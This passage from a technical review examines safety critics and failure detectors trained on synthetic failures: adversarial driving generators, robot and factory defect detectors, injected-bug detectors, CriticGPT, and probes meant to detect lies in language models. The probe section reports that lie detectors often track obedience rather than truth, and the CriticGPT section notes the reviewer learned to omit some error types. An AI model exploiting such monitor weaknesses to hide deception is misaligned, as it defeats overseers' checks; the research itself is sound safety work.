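At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8 percent of CoDRA's episodes, compared with at least 54 percent for the five main comparison methods. At a force of 6, above the training limit of 5, CoDRA's advantage was marginal. When Lee and Lee changed the weights of the poles instead, CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations, but in the ninth its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best method.

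CoDRA's results were weaker with a single pole. Its average cost was 1.91 without any force, compared with 0.59 for RARL, and 34.1 under a force of 6, compared with 28.5. These results showed no advantage for CoDRA, though the costs varied too much between training runs to establish that it was worse. Lee and Lee suggest that the method helps most when an unrestrained adversary would be most disruptive, as with two poles, where a fall ends the episode.

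These experiments evaluated controllers and did not measure whether the adversary's pushes had become more realistic. CoDRA's two critics estimate future cost and future disturbance, not the chance of failure. Apart from the discount, the denominator treats a push of 1 held for 100 steps the same as a single push of 10. It matches the likelihood penalty in adaptive stress testing only if disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. These conditions rarely hold for wind and never for a driver's actions.

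### The largest feasible region

Neither kind of limit addresses whether the system could have avoided the accident. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, do so for driving with the largest feasible region, which is the set of all states from which at least one policy can still avoid a collision. They define a violation function h(s), which is −1 when the test car is clear of other vehicles and a positive number M when it is within 10 centimetres of one. The value of a state is then

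V*(s) = min over policies of max over times t of h(s_t)

The value measures the worst moment under the best policy, as it does in a latent safety filter. The signs are reversed here, so the largest feasible region contains every state with V*(s) ≤ 0.

For example, a car might be 10 metres from a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer and brakes that can decelerate it at up to 8 metres per second squared. At 12 metres per second it needs 9 metres to stop, so its state is feasible. At 14 metres per second it needs 12.25 metres, so its state is infeasible.

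Nobody can try every policy in traffic, so Chen and colleagues estimate the region from 300,000 recorded steps in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two driving programs supplied 100,000 steps each in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied another 100,000 while an adversary attacked it. A network Q(s, a) learns the value of each recorded action from the same discounted equation as a latent safety filter's critic, again with the signs reversed. A second network, V, learns to approximate the lowest of these values in each state. An error counts nine times as much when Q is below V as when it is above, which pulls V towards the value of the best recorded action. If an emergency swerve would have prevented an accident but no recorded driver tried it, the network may classify the accident as unavoidable.

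The choice of M also moves the boundary. Chen and colleagues set M to 18, which kept the average value over the data near zero, as earlier work had recommended. But a network that cannot distinguish two situations averages their values. With collisions valued at 18 and safe outcomes at −1, the average is positive when more than one outcome in 19 is a collision, so an ambiguous state may count as infeasible even when most of its outcomes are safe.

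FREA uses the trained network to restrain an adversary that controls selected cars near the test car. It rewards the adversary for reaching a point on the test car's route, not for hitting the car. When the test car's current and next states are both feasible, training reinforces moves that earn this reward. If either state is infeasible, training instead favours moves that bring the test car back towards the feasible region.

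Chen and colleagues compared FREA with the same adversary without a feasibility limit, and with a version that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the test car enters an infeasible state. They also adapted KING, an earlier method that optimises the other cars' trajectories to cause collisions. The infeasible share in the table is the proportion of states before a collision that the network classified as infeasible.

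| Adversary | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible share, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible share, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | 66.0% | not tested | not tested |
| No feasibility limit | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Penalty in the reward | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

FREA still caused more near misses than ordinary traffic, which suggests that its low collision rate did not come from making the adversary harmless. In Town05, its remaining collisions also became unavoidable later, when the cars were on average 6.3 metres apart, compared with 10.6 metres without the limit.

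Chen and colleagues also trained new driving policies against each kind of traffic. When they tested these policies against FREA in Town05, the collision rate was 39 percent after training in ordinary traffic, 36 percent after training against the unlimited adversary and 31 percent after training against FREA. In ordinary traffic in the same town, the rates were 11, 17 and 3 percent respectively. Training against the unlimited adversary had made ordinary driving worse, which fits the argument that unavoidable crashes are poor training material. In Town02, however, all three policies crashed in about 40 percent of runs in ordinary traffic.

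### Adding likely behaviour and physical limits

A scenario can be avoidable but still unrealistic. FREA's cars sometimes mounted the pavement, crossed a solid line, or reversed towards the test car after missing it. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a model trained on recorded traffic to make such behaviour less common. Every half second, the model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by how likely a driver would be to choose them. The adversary may use only the top 20. Among those that leave the test car in the feasible region, it picks the one that brings the cars closest together. If none does, it picks the one with the lowest infeasibility value.

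Cui and colleagues tested the scenarios in two stages. In one, the test car followed its recorded path without reacting, and the collision rate measured how aggressive the adversary was. In the other, a driving program called DiffusionPlanner controlled the car, and the solution rate measured how often it avoided an accident. The methods compared included ReGentS, which adjusts trajectories by gradient descent, SAFE-SIM, which uses a diffusion model, and ADV-BMT, which generates traffic in reverse. The tests used 1,000 scenarios from each of two datasets of recorded traffic, Waymo and nuPlan.

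| Method | Collision rate, Waymo | Solution rate, Waymo | Collision rate, nuPlan | Solution rate, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 59.0% | 69.1% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 74.9% | 61.5% |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 87.7% | 31.0% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 80.1% |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7% | 52.7% | not tested | not tested |

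Removing the feasible region raised the collision rate by only 6.6 percentage points but lowered the solution rate by 33.8. The feasible region therefore excluded mostly scenarios in which DiffusionPlanner could not avoid a collision, while making the scenarios only slightly less aggressive.

The limit of 20 choices has the same weakness as a cap on each push. If the adversary always picks a move one fifth as likely as the most likely one, after eight seconds, or 16 choices, its path is about 150 billion times less likely than the path made of the most likely moves. That path would look like pursuit even though each choice in it could pass as normal driving.

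Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, object that FREA's region depends on the driving program and therefore mixes the program's limitations with those of physics. By definition the region covers every possible policy, so the objection applies to the estimate, which comes from the recorded driving of particular programs. ScenePilot replaces it with a formula. When one car follows another and both can brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of at least

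v_r²/2a_r − v_f²/2a_f

where r marks the rear car and f the front one. At 20 and 10 metres per second, with both cars braking at 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 18.75 metres. The method makes a similar calculation for sideways movement, and adds the distance that the car could steer aside before impact. It combines the results into a score σ, which is negative when Ruan and colleagues consider a collision unavoidable.

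They derived these distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an established set of rules for safe driving distances, but removed its allowance for reaction time because it would have excluded many avoidable near misses. The score therefore assumes a driver who reacts instantly and brakes as hard as possible. At 20 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds would add 4 metres to the distance.

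ScenePilot also trains a network, Φ, to predict the risk that the test car will crash under its current driving program. Φ is a safety critic, since it learns by passing collision signals backwards through the recursion. If σ is too low now or at the next step, the adversary's training favours restoring it; otherwise, it favours states with a high Φ. The aim is to find accidents that a car could physically avoid but the current program does not.

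ScenePilot caused collisions in 89.3 percent of runs across eight types of traffic scenario and three driving programs. The best of seven earlier generators, ChatScene, reached 83.1 percent, and the others ranged from 58.4 to 82.0 percent. In right turns, ScenePilot's rate was 91 percent, compared with 12 percent when only the risk network guided the adversary and 74 percent when only the physical score did.

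These rates partly reflect how little the three programs could perceive. Each received four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate, and whether a vehicle was in front. No policy with those inputs could detect a car approaching from the side, even if there was enough time to brake. When Ruan and colleagues generated left-turn scenarios against CARLA's own autopilot and replayed them on more capable programs, collision rates were 15 percent for AIM-BEV and 16 percent for TransFuser. A critic for a system with limited sensors needs to predict the accidents that system cannot avoid, even when they are physically avoidable.

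Training on the generated scenarios did improve a driving policy. Its collision rate on held-out routes was 85.4 percent at first, 13.4 percent after further training on ChatScene's scenarios, and 7.2 percent after training on ScenePilot's. ScenePilot's scenarios led to fewer collisions in lane changes (12.5 percent, compared with 55 percent for ChatScene's) but more with obstacles on a straight road (20 percent, compared with 5 percent).

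### Rules about who caused the crash

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use explicit traffic rules to decide which failures to keep. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measurements over time, and based them on an international standard for highway test scenarios. A collision is invalid if, at any time before it, the adversary's car

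- cut in ahead of the test car at less than a safe distance,
- braked in front of it at less than a safe distance, or
- accelerated behind it in the same lane.

Every other collision between the two cars counts as a valid failure of the test car. In the same lane, with a as the braking deceleration, l as the leading car and f as the following one, the safe distance is

d = v_f²/2a − v_l²/2a + v_f · τ + 5 metres

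The reaction time τ is 0.2 seconds and a is 5 metres per second squared. When both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. When the follower travels at 29 metres per second and the leader at 20, it is about 55 metres.

The adversary is trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a small reward at each step for coming closer than the safe distance and a bonus of 30 for a valid collision. For an invalid collision, it receives a penalty that grows with how far it broke the distance rule. A genetic algorithm then replays the successful attacks from different starting positions, speeds and lanes, and keeps and recombines the starting conditions that work best. The test car still reacts during these replays, so a new starting position can expose a different mistake.

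With a budget of 4,000 tests for each of two driving programs, Dynasto found about 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the same rule-trained adversary without the genetic search. Both methods used the same rules, so the gain came from varying the starting conditions. The rules also helped, since the rule-trained adversary found more valid failures than an earlier one rewarded for any collision. Even a genetic search over fixed sequences of moves did better than that earlier adversary. About 200 distinct failures per program fell into roughly 12 patterns, such as failing to brake behind a slowing car. The tests used a two-dimensional simulator with two cars on a two-lane road.

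The rules assign blame, which is useful for testing a driving program but only partly suited to training a safety critic. When both cars are travelling at the same speed, a cut-in at 9 metres breaks the 10-metre rule, but a driver who reacts promptly could often avoid the collision. Reckless cut-ins and rear-end collisions also happen on real roads, and a critic that never trained on them may fail to warn of them. Filtering by these rules removes many of the adversary's unrealistic attacks, but also some real hazards.

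### When another critic draws the boundary

FREA and SaFeR estimate the feasible region with a learned safety critic trained on simulated driving, some of it adversarial, so this critic can have the same faults it is supposed to prevent in the next one. If it has learned to associate the adversary's driving style with danger, it may classify avoidable attacks as infeasible, and the generator will then leave those examples out of the next critic's training data. Errors in the other direction let unavoidable crashes through, and training pushes the adversary toward these errors because it keeps receiving reward wherever the first critic classifies the state as feasible.

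Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their region changes with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to too little data. To check the region, they mapped it for several traffic situations, and the infeasible area grew with speed, as it should. The infeasible shares they report are weaker evidence, because they come from the same network that limited FREA's adversary.

Cui and colleagues provide a better test by having DiffusionPlanner drive through each scenario. If it succeeds, the accident was avoidable in the simulator, whatever the value network had estimated. If it fails, another driver might still have succeeded, so the solution rate is a lower limit on the share of avoidable scenarios. The test is not fully independent, because DiffusionPlanner also drove the car in a third of the data used to train SaFeR's feasible region, so the region may favour situations that this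 planner handles well.

Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert instead of a learned region. They run the expert in each generated scenario, give it the future movements of all the other vehicles, and call the scenario solvable if the expert avoids collisions and completes at least 85 percent of its route. They then adjust the generator to make solvable trajectories more likely relative to unsolvable ones. The number of unsolvable trajectories fell from 606 to 20, and the solvable share rose from 96.05 to 99.87 percent. The scenarios remained about as dangerous, since the average shortest time to collision changed only from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds.

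The same expert supplied the training preferences and the final score, so those figures mainly show that the generator learned to satisfy that expert. The expert also knows the future, so it can escape situations that would defeat any driver without that knowledge. The starting figure is still informative, because it suggests that the share of accidents that count as unavoidable depends heavily on the driver. Only about 4 percent of the original generator's trajectories were unsolvable for this expert, while DiffusionPlanner failed in 68 percent of ADV-BMT's Waymo scenarios, though the generators and data also differed.

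### Unavoidable accidents that a critic should learn

A policy learns from differences between actions, so a scenario in which every action ends in a crash teaches it little. A critic also has to recognise inescapable states so that it can learn to avoid the states that lead to them.

Suppose the car in the earlier example, 10 metres from an obstacle, could have either braked or sped up one step earlier. Speeding up brings it to 14 metres per second, where a crash is certain on the next step. With a discount of 0.9, the crash scores 1, the infeasible state before it scores 0.9, and the decision to speed up scores 0.81. A filter that deletes every episode containing an infeasible state removes all three values, leaving the critic no evidence that speeding up was dangerous.

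Almost every crash includes a state from which the system can no longer avoid a collision. Chen and colleagues note that any path to a collision must contain such infeasible states, and Ruan and colleagues leave out the last 0.8 seconds before impact when they count physically invalid moments. A filter for critic training would therefore do better to test feasibility when the disturbance begins. If the system could still have avoided the crash at that point, the whole episode is useful, including the part after the crash became unavoidable. The critic that estimates FREA's feasible region needed both safe and unsafe trajectories to learn the region's boundary.

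Accidents that were unavoidable from the outset can also stay in the data if they are weighted to match their real frequency. Suppose they make up one in ten generated episodes but only one in a million real ones. Giving each a weight of 0.00001 would restore the real proportion, and the critic could recognise the doomed state without treating every approach to it as dangerous. The real rate is hard to obtain because the accidents are rare and crash records seldom show whether a better driver could have avoided the crash.

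All six studies ran their experiments in simulation, and their main results concern the scenarios or the policies trained on them. Collisions fell after training on ScenePilot's scenarios, which is good evidence that avoidable failures can improve a driving policy. To test whether they also make a critic more accurate, researchers would need to train one critic on filtered failures and another on unfiltered ones, then test both on the same recorded accidents and ordinary drives.

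## Detectors that learned shortcuts from synthetic failures

The clearest measurements of learned shortcuts come from supervised detectors rather than from critics trained by reinforcement learning. These measurements require real failures, which detector builders often have because factories photograph damaged products and software projects keep records of fixed bugs.

Some of this evidence also applies to safety critics, because the critic in a latent safety filter inherits the errors of the classifier that labels its failures. But the effect sizes measured in detectors can't be used to predict those in critics, because a critic's errors also depend on its discount, its threshold and the policy.

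A detector that does worse on real failures than on synthetic ones may have learned a shortcut feature, or it may have a coverage gap because its generator never produced failures or scenes like the real ones. More varied synthetic failures can close a coverage gap, while more failures with the same artifact only strengthen a shortcut. A drop in accuracy alone can't prove a shortcut. Researchers also have to separate the suspected feature from the failure, for instance by creating examples that have the feature but no failure, and show that the detector's output follows the feature.

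### Two ways to make robot failures

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) made failures from recordings of successful robot runs by changing only the instructions. For half of the examples, they swapped the instruction for another of the same type, such as "lift the blue block" for a run in which the robot lifts the red one. Their detector, also called I-FailSense, is a vision-language model that takes several frames of a run and an instruction and decides whether the robot carried out the instruction.

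Both classes contain the same kind of recording, so the detector cannot infer the label from the images alone. It has to compare the images with the instruction.

Training had two stages. Grislain and colleagues first adapted the language model on 34 simulated tasks, then attached three small classifiers, or heads, to different layers of the network and combined their votes with the model's own answer. On held-out simulated runs, the detector was right up to 91 percent of the time. They then tested it on 276 examples from real robots, half of them with swapped instructions, after training the heads on different data:

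| Training data for the heads | Accuracy, one viewpoint | Accuracy, two viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 56% | 62% |
| Simulated and real runs | 66% | 68% |
| Real runs | 71% | 74% |

Training on simulated runs made the heads worse even when real runs were available. The best version only matched Qwen2.5-VL, a larger general-purpose model that scored 75 percent without training on this task.

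The paper is unclear about whether the simulation-trained detector mostly raised false alarms or mostly missed failures. It defines success as the positive class. By that definition, the two-viewpoint version correctly labelled 44 of 138 successes and 127 of 138 mismatches, so most of its errors would be false alarms. But Grislain and colleagues say the detector had difficulty recognising failures, which would make most of its errors misses.

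Either way, this is a gap in coverage, not a proven shortcut. The heads had no real images to learn from, and the way the examples were paired left little in a recording to reveal its label. The real test also contained no failed motions, since every "failure" was a successful run with the wrong instruction.

I-FailSense also correctly labelled 89 percent of 400 failures from a second simulator, although most were physical errors such as a missed grasp. That test included no successes, so a detector that called every run a failure would have scored 100 percent.

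For Guardian, Pacaud and colleagues altered the motion itself in simulation, as well as the instructions and final images of real recordings. This gave about 18,000 simulated training examples and 13,000 based on real recordings, each set balanced between successes and failures. They trained the same model on each set and on both, then measured accuracy on three real benchmarks that it had not trained on:

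| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Based on real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on simulated failures alone left the model 9 points worse on RoboVQA than no failure training. The combined set gave the best results on every test, which seems to contradict the result for I-FailSense. One difference is that Pacaud and colleagues generated many kinds of failure from each source, whereas Grislain and colleagues generated one. The combined set was also larger than either part, and accuracy rose steadily with the amount of data, so some of the gain may come from size.

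Pacaud and colleagues also tested I-FailSense on executed actions in these benchmarks. On RoboFail, the released version scored 43 percent, and retraining it on Guardian's failure data raised this to 76 percent, compared with 86 percent for Guardian. On the other two benchmarks, retraining raised its scores from 47 to 55 percent and from 53 to 58 percent, compared with 77 and 85 percent for Guardian. Better training data therefore explains much of the difference on RoboFail but little of it on the other two. Guardian is also a larger model, and it processes each image separately instead of combining them into one.

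To check coverage, Pacaud and colleagues ran a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and hand-labelled three failures per task. The mix of failure types was similar to that in the generated data. This check cannot reveal artifacts, because a generated failure can be of the right type and still contain traces of how it was made. Guardian recognised 96 percent of failures in which nothing had changed, but these include examples with a copied final image, so it is unclear whether the model compares scenes or pixels. It caught only 61 percent of failures in which the robot left the right object in the wrong place or state, although it had trained on many such failures.

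Guardian was nonetheless useful on a real robot arm, which retried a step whenever the detector reported a failure. The arm completed 43 of 120 runs with no detector and 82 with Guardian. With the same language model but no failure training, it completed 53. In the 60 runs without deliberate disturbances, however, using the untrained model reduced successes from 34 with no detector to 28. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's poor ability to distinguish success from failure.

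### Painted defects on factory containers

Reusable factory containers collect scratches and stains, which makes real damage hard to distinguish from harmless wear. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) used 3,085 photographs of four container types, 1,156 of which showed defects. In their main method for making synthetic defects, they turned random noise into an irregular patch, placed it mainly on the container, filled it with an altered texture and blended it into the image. Each patch covered 1 to 3 percent of the image, to match the measured size of real defects.

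The detector was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that took its features from an image network already trained on other data. The study reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

Trained on real defect-free images and only synthetic defects, the classifier reached 0.70 on real defects. It reached 0.81 with 5 percent of the real training defects and 0.88 with 10 percent, which is at most about 29 images per container type on average. The paper's main text describes the real defects as an addition to the synthetic ones, but a caption describes the classifier as trained on 10 percent of the real ones. The result shows that training on real defects helped, but not whether the synthetic ones still contributed.

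Changing the noise made little difference. Wahyudi and colleagues tried ten types of noise with a cruder method, which placed patches covering 5 to 25 percent of the image anywhere in it, and the classifier scored between 0.47 and 0.64.

To find out why, they measured how each kind of defect shifts an image's features. Write d_syn for the average difference between a synthetic defect and the sound image it was made from, and d_real for the average features of real defective images minus the average features of sound ones. The angle between the two shifts is

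θ = arccos[ (d_syn · d_real) / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖) ]

An angle of 0° means that synthetic and real defects change the features in the same direction, and 90° means that the changes are unrelated. Sampling noise also produces an angle, so Wahyudi and colleagues split the real defects in half and compared the halves. They repeated the measurements on MVTec AD, a standard benchmark of 15 product categories:

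| Images | Synthetic against real | Real against real | AUROC, synthetic only | AUROC, 10% of real defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 73° | 23° | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Benchmark objects | 65° | 37° | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Benchmark textures | 42° | 15° | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The cosine of the angle between the synthetic and real shifts gives a rough estimate of how strongly a detector would respond to real defects. If a linear classifier's weights pointed exactly along the synthetic shift, a real defect on a benchmark texture would move its score 74 percent as far as a synthetic shift of the same size, but a real defect on a container would move it only 29 percent as far. For textures such as wood or carpet, where a noise patch and a real flaw both interrupt a regular surface, synthetic defects were enough for training.

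Wahyudi and colleagues say only that the angle is "possibly" the reason for the poor transfer. The pattern is based on three groups, and the objects have nearly as large an angle as the containers but a much higher score. The real shift compares different containers, so it may also include differences unrelated to damage. For example, the damaged containers may be more worn.

Every defective training image had a blended patch and no sound image did, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the blending. A large angle does not prove that it learned this shortcut, because it could also have learned to recognise surface patches correctly but missed real defects of another kind. Blending a harmless patch of container texture into sound images would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not include that control.

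The same noise worked much better inside three unsupervised methods, which model the appearance of defect-free images and flag deviations. DRAEM adds a noise patch to a defect-free image and trains a network to restore the original. A defect then shows up as a difference between the input and the restored image. The other two methods, DSR and SuperSimpleNet, apply the noise to internal features instead of pixels. With their usual noise and no real defects, the three scored between 0.87 and 0.90. A logistic regression trained on DRAEM's noise patches as labelled defects scored 0.65.

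Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that for these unsupervised methods, synthetic defects apparently only need to differ from images of sound containers. A classifier has to learn what a defect looks like, so bad examples teach it the wrong pattern. An unsupervised method can detect a real crack that looks nothing like the noise, because sound containers have no cracks. But the comparison also changed the networks and the training, so the role of the noise may not explain the whole difference. The more careful recipe did not help the unsupervised methods, and SuperSimpleNet fell to 0.42 because the patches were too small for it.

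### Edited images that did transfer

Classifiers can sometimes learn from synthetic defects alone. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tried to detect products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. A person described each correct product, a language model proposed 20 ways to break the description, and an image editor applied one of them to each normal image. For a box with one pushpin in each compartment, one edit added a second pin to a compartment. After removing failed edits, they trained a classifier on 1,778 normal images and 1,463 edited ones.

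The classifier's average AUROC on real photographs was 94.9 percent. None of these test images had been through the editor, so a classifier that relied only on the editor's traces would have scored about 50 percent. The traces could still have served as a shortcut during training, because no normal training image had been through the editor, and Efe and Temizel acknowledge that seams around an edit might do so. This may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but the study did not compare training with and without the traces.

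The content of the edits probably explains much of the difference from the container study. A second pushpin breaks the same rule in an edited photograph as in a real one, while a textured patch only loosely resembles a dent or a crack. Efe and Temizel also trained the whole image network and used a benchmark photographed under controlled conditions, both of which should make transfer easier.

Their results also show a weakness in methods that judge an image by its distance from normal ones. When they darkened some test images and shrank others, CSAD, the best such method on unaltered images, fell from 97.7 to 68.1 percent. Four methods of this type lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points because they gave many sound products high anomaly scores. The classifier lost 0.7 points, even when trained without changes in brightness or size. Efe and Temizel did not test the three methods from the container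 study, but any method that treats departures from normal as damage could raise similar false alarms when the lighting changes.

### Injected bugs and real bugs

Software researchers had met this problem earlier, when they trained bug detectors on working programs into which they had inserted mistakes, such as replacing one variable with another. The detectors scored above 90 percent on test sets made the same way, but in real software repositories, fewer than 10 percent of their warnings pointed to actual bugs.

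He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, separated two causes of this drop. They first replaced the inserted bugs in a balanced test set with real ones. Recall, the share of bugs the detector finds, fell by 56 percentage points, while precision, the share of warnings that are correct, fell by only 7. They then added enough bug-free code to imitate real repositories, and precision dropped to 3 percent.

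Precision collapsed mostly because real bugs are rare. The final test set for wrong variables had 336 functions with a real bug and 61,539 without. A detector trained only on inserted bugs found 35 percent of the real ones, and 3.4 percent of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 5 percent of the functions without bugs. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision on a balanced test set would be 87 percent. A safety critic has the same problem, since nearly all the states it judges are safe.

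The remedy that He and colleagues propose has two phases. The detector first trains on about 147,000 inserted bugs and as many sound functions, and then on 626 real bugs among 119,000 sound functions. They compared this with other arrangements for two types of bug:

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Recall | Wrong operator: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
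| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Both kinds mixed in one phase | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Inserted bugs, then inserted bugs at a realistic rate | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of real bugs, because the second phase has the same proportion of sound code in both. Real bugs more than doubled recall for wrong variables and raised it sevenfold for wrong operators, and precision also rose. The final detector still found only 46 of the 336 wrong variables and raised 25 false alarms.

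These results do not prove that the detector learned a shortcut. Each inserted bug had its correct original in the training set, often differing by a single word or symbol, so the detector could not tell the classes apart by programming style. But the program that inserted the bugs chose among the possible mistakes at random, and a randomly chosen variable may look more out of place than one a programmer might confuse with the right one. A detector that looks for odd variables would do well on inserted bugs and miss more plausible ones. The same drop would also occur if the inserted bugs did not include enough of the mistakes people make.

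He and colleagues also tried BugLab, which learns what bugs to insert while its detector trains. On the same type of network and without a second phase, it raised recall for real wrong-variable bugs from 36 to 51 percent. Precision stayed at about 1 percent, so about 99 percent of its warnings were still false alarms.

### What CriticGPT learned to leave out

CriticGPT is a language model that reviews code and comments on the problems it finds, so it is not a safety critic as defined here. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it at OpenAI, mostly on code into which paid programmers had inserted subtle bugs. The programmers tested each bug on an existing reviewing model, which had to miss it in at least one of three attempts. People then ranked competing reviews of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they preferred.

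The version trained this way outperformed ChatGPT by more on inserted bugs than on mistakes that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, including some errors it might otherwise have mentioned. They do not name the types or give the size of the effect. The reward had favored reviews that found the inserted bug and avoided petty or false complaints, so comments on other errors seldom increased it.

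They also looked for obvious marks left by inserting the bugs, by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did this poorly and larger ones did better. A classifier's success is hard to interpret because it might have recognised either a mark of the editing or the bug itself. The cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong are more informative. CriticGPT still found the inserted bug in about 54 percent of them, so it was not relying only on whatever had misled the classifier.

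Training on inserted bugs helped on balance. Models trained only on reviews of unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, probably because people agree less about which review is better when nobody has told them where the bug is. On natural bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63 percent of the time. A search procedure made the model comment on more passages, then kept the reviews with the best predicted ratings. This improved results on both kinds of bug and recovered some of the lost coverage.

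### Lie detectors that track obedience

The strongest evidence of a shortcut comes from lie detectors for language models. These detectors are probes, linear classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether the answer it is giving is true. Developers usually make the lies used as training examples by instructing the model to deceive or by replacing its answer with a false one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined which features such probes had learned. It counted an answer as a lie if the answer contradicted what the model says in its ordinary role as an assistant.

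The researchers asked three language models 1,486 factual questions, once with the model acting as an ordinary assistant and once with it playing someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But every false answer followed a prompt that assigned a role and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In a second test, they placed both the true and the false answers after the same role prompt.

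A third test set truth against obedience. The model received an instruction to answer in square brackets and was asked for the sum of 7 and 6. One prepared answer was correct but in round brackets, "(13)". The other was wrong but followed the instruction, "[11]". The AUROC values here are for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and measure how reliably a probe ranks true answers above false ones:

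| Training examples for the probe | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, with a follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Opposite instructions, supervised version | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Opposite instructions, unsupervised version | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
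| Simple statements and forced-opposite questions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A probe that only lacked suitable examples would score about 0.5 in the last column. A score near zero means the probe almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The ninth scored 0.96, but it ranked most answers in the wrong order in the first test. A lack of suitable examples cannot explain these results, because the researchers varied obedience separately from truth.

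The last row shows their own remedy. In a forced-opposite question, the model is told to answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", or the reverse. The training set includes both answers and labels each as true or false, so the obedient answer is now the false one. The perfect score in the last column is partly by design, since the training examples contained the same conflict. The rise from 0.89 to 0.98 under role prompts is better evidence, because the probe wasn't trained on any examples of role-playing.

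### Adding some real failures

Real failures have the most support of the remedies tried in these studies. They helped with containers, code and robots, and the amounts used ranged from a few dozen images to several thousand recordings. They can counter a shortcut because they lack the generator's artifact, and they can fill a gap in coverage because they may include kinds of failure that the generator never made.

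The effect of real bugs depends on how they are added to the training. When He and colleagues mixed 626 real bugs with 147,000 inserted ones, the real ones made up 0.4 percent of the bugs and had little effect. In the worked example with one hazard and one artifact, a share that small would raise the score of a real failure only from 0.08 to 0.11. Keeping the real bugs for a second phase prevented the inserted ones from overwhelming them, and also meant that every example in that phase came from the same source.

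Krassnig and Gruber (2025), in *ISP-AD*, use a different method on photographs of screen-printed surfaces. Their dataset has 245,664 synthetic defects but only 711 real ones, 446 of them available for training. During training, real defects replace synthetic examples with a fixed probability of at most one in four, so they appear far more often than their share of the dataset. They report that even a small number of real defects improved detection of kinds of defect not seen in training. They start with synthetic defects alone and retrain as the factory finds real ones. The same schedule would suit a robot that has not yet failed.

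Adding a few real failures can also lower a detector's recall. As He and colleagues increased the real data in their second phase from zero, recall fell at first and began to recover only at around 16 to 32 percent of the full set. The way real failures are labelled also affects what a detector reports. Of 100 sampled warnings about wrong operators in current repositories, only 6 pointed to bugs and 80 concerned poor style, because the recorded "bugs" in the training data included many style corrections.

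### Processing both classes identically

Running safe examples through the generator too should prevent a detector from identifying failures by a mark the generator leaves on all its output. Nobody in these studies trained the same detector with and without this step, so the evidence for this is indirect.

The probes provide the best comparison. Three were trained on prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, and their scores fell by 0.10, 0.42 and 0.57 when both answers followed the same role prompt. Two earlier probes were trained on true and false answers to identical prompts, and their scores fell by about 0.01. The probes differed in other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect if identical prompts had kept the two earlier probes from using the prompt as a shortcut.

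If normal and anomalous images are only partly matched, a detector can still learn the remaining differences. Efe and Temizel applied the same blur, noise and compression to both classes, which may have hidden some traces of the image editor, but only the anomalies had been through the editor. Using the editor to make a harmless change to each normal image, such as moving a pushpin within its own compartment, would complete the match. Matching also doesn't improve the training data's coverage. The recordings for I-FailSense were matched almost perfectly, but its simulation-trained version still failed on real robots.

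### Pairing safe and hazardous versions

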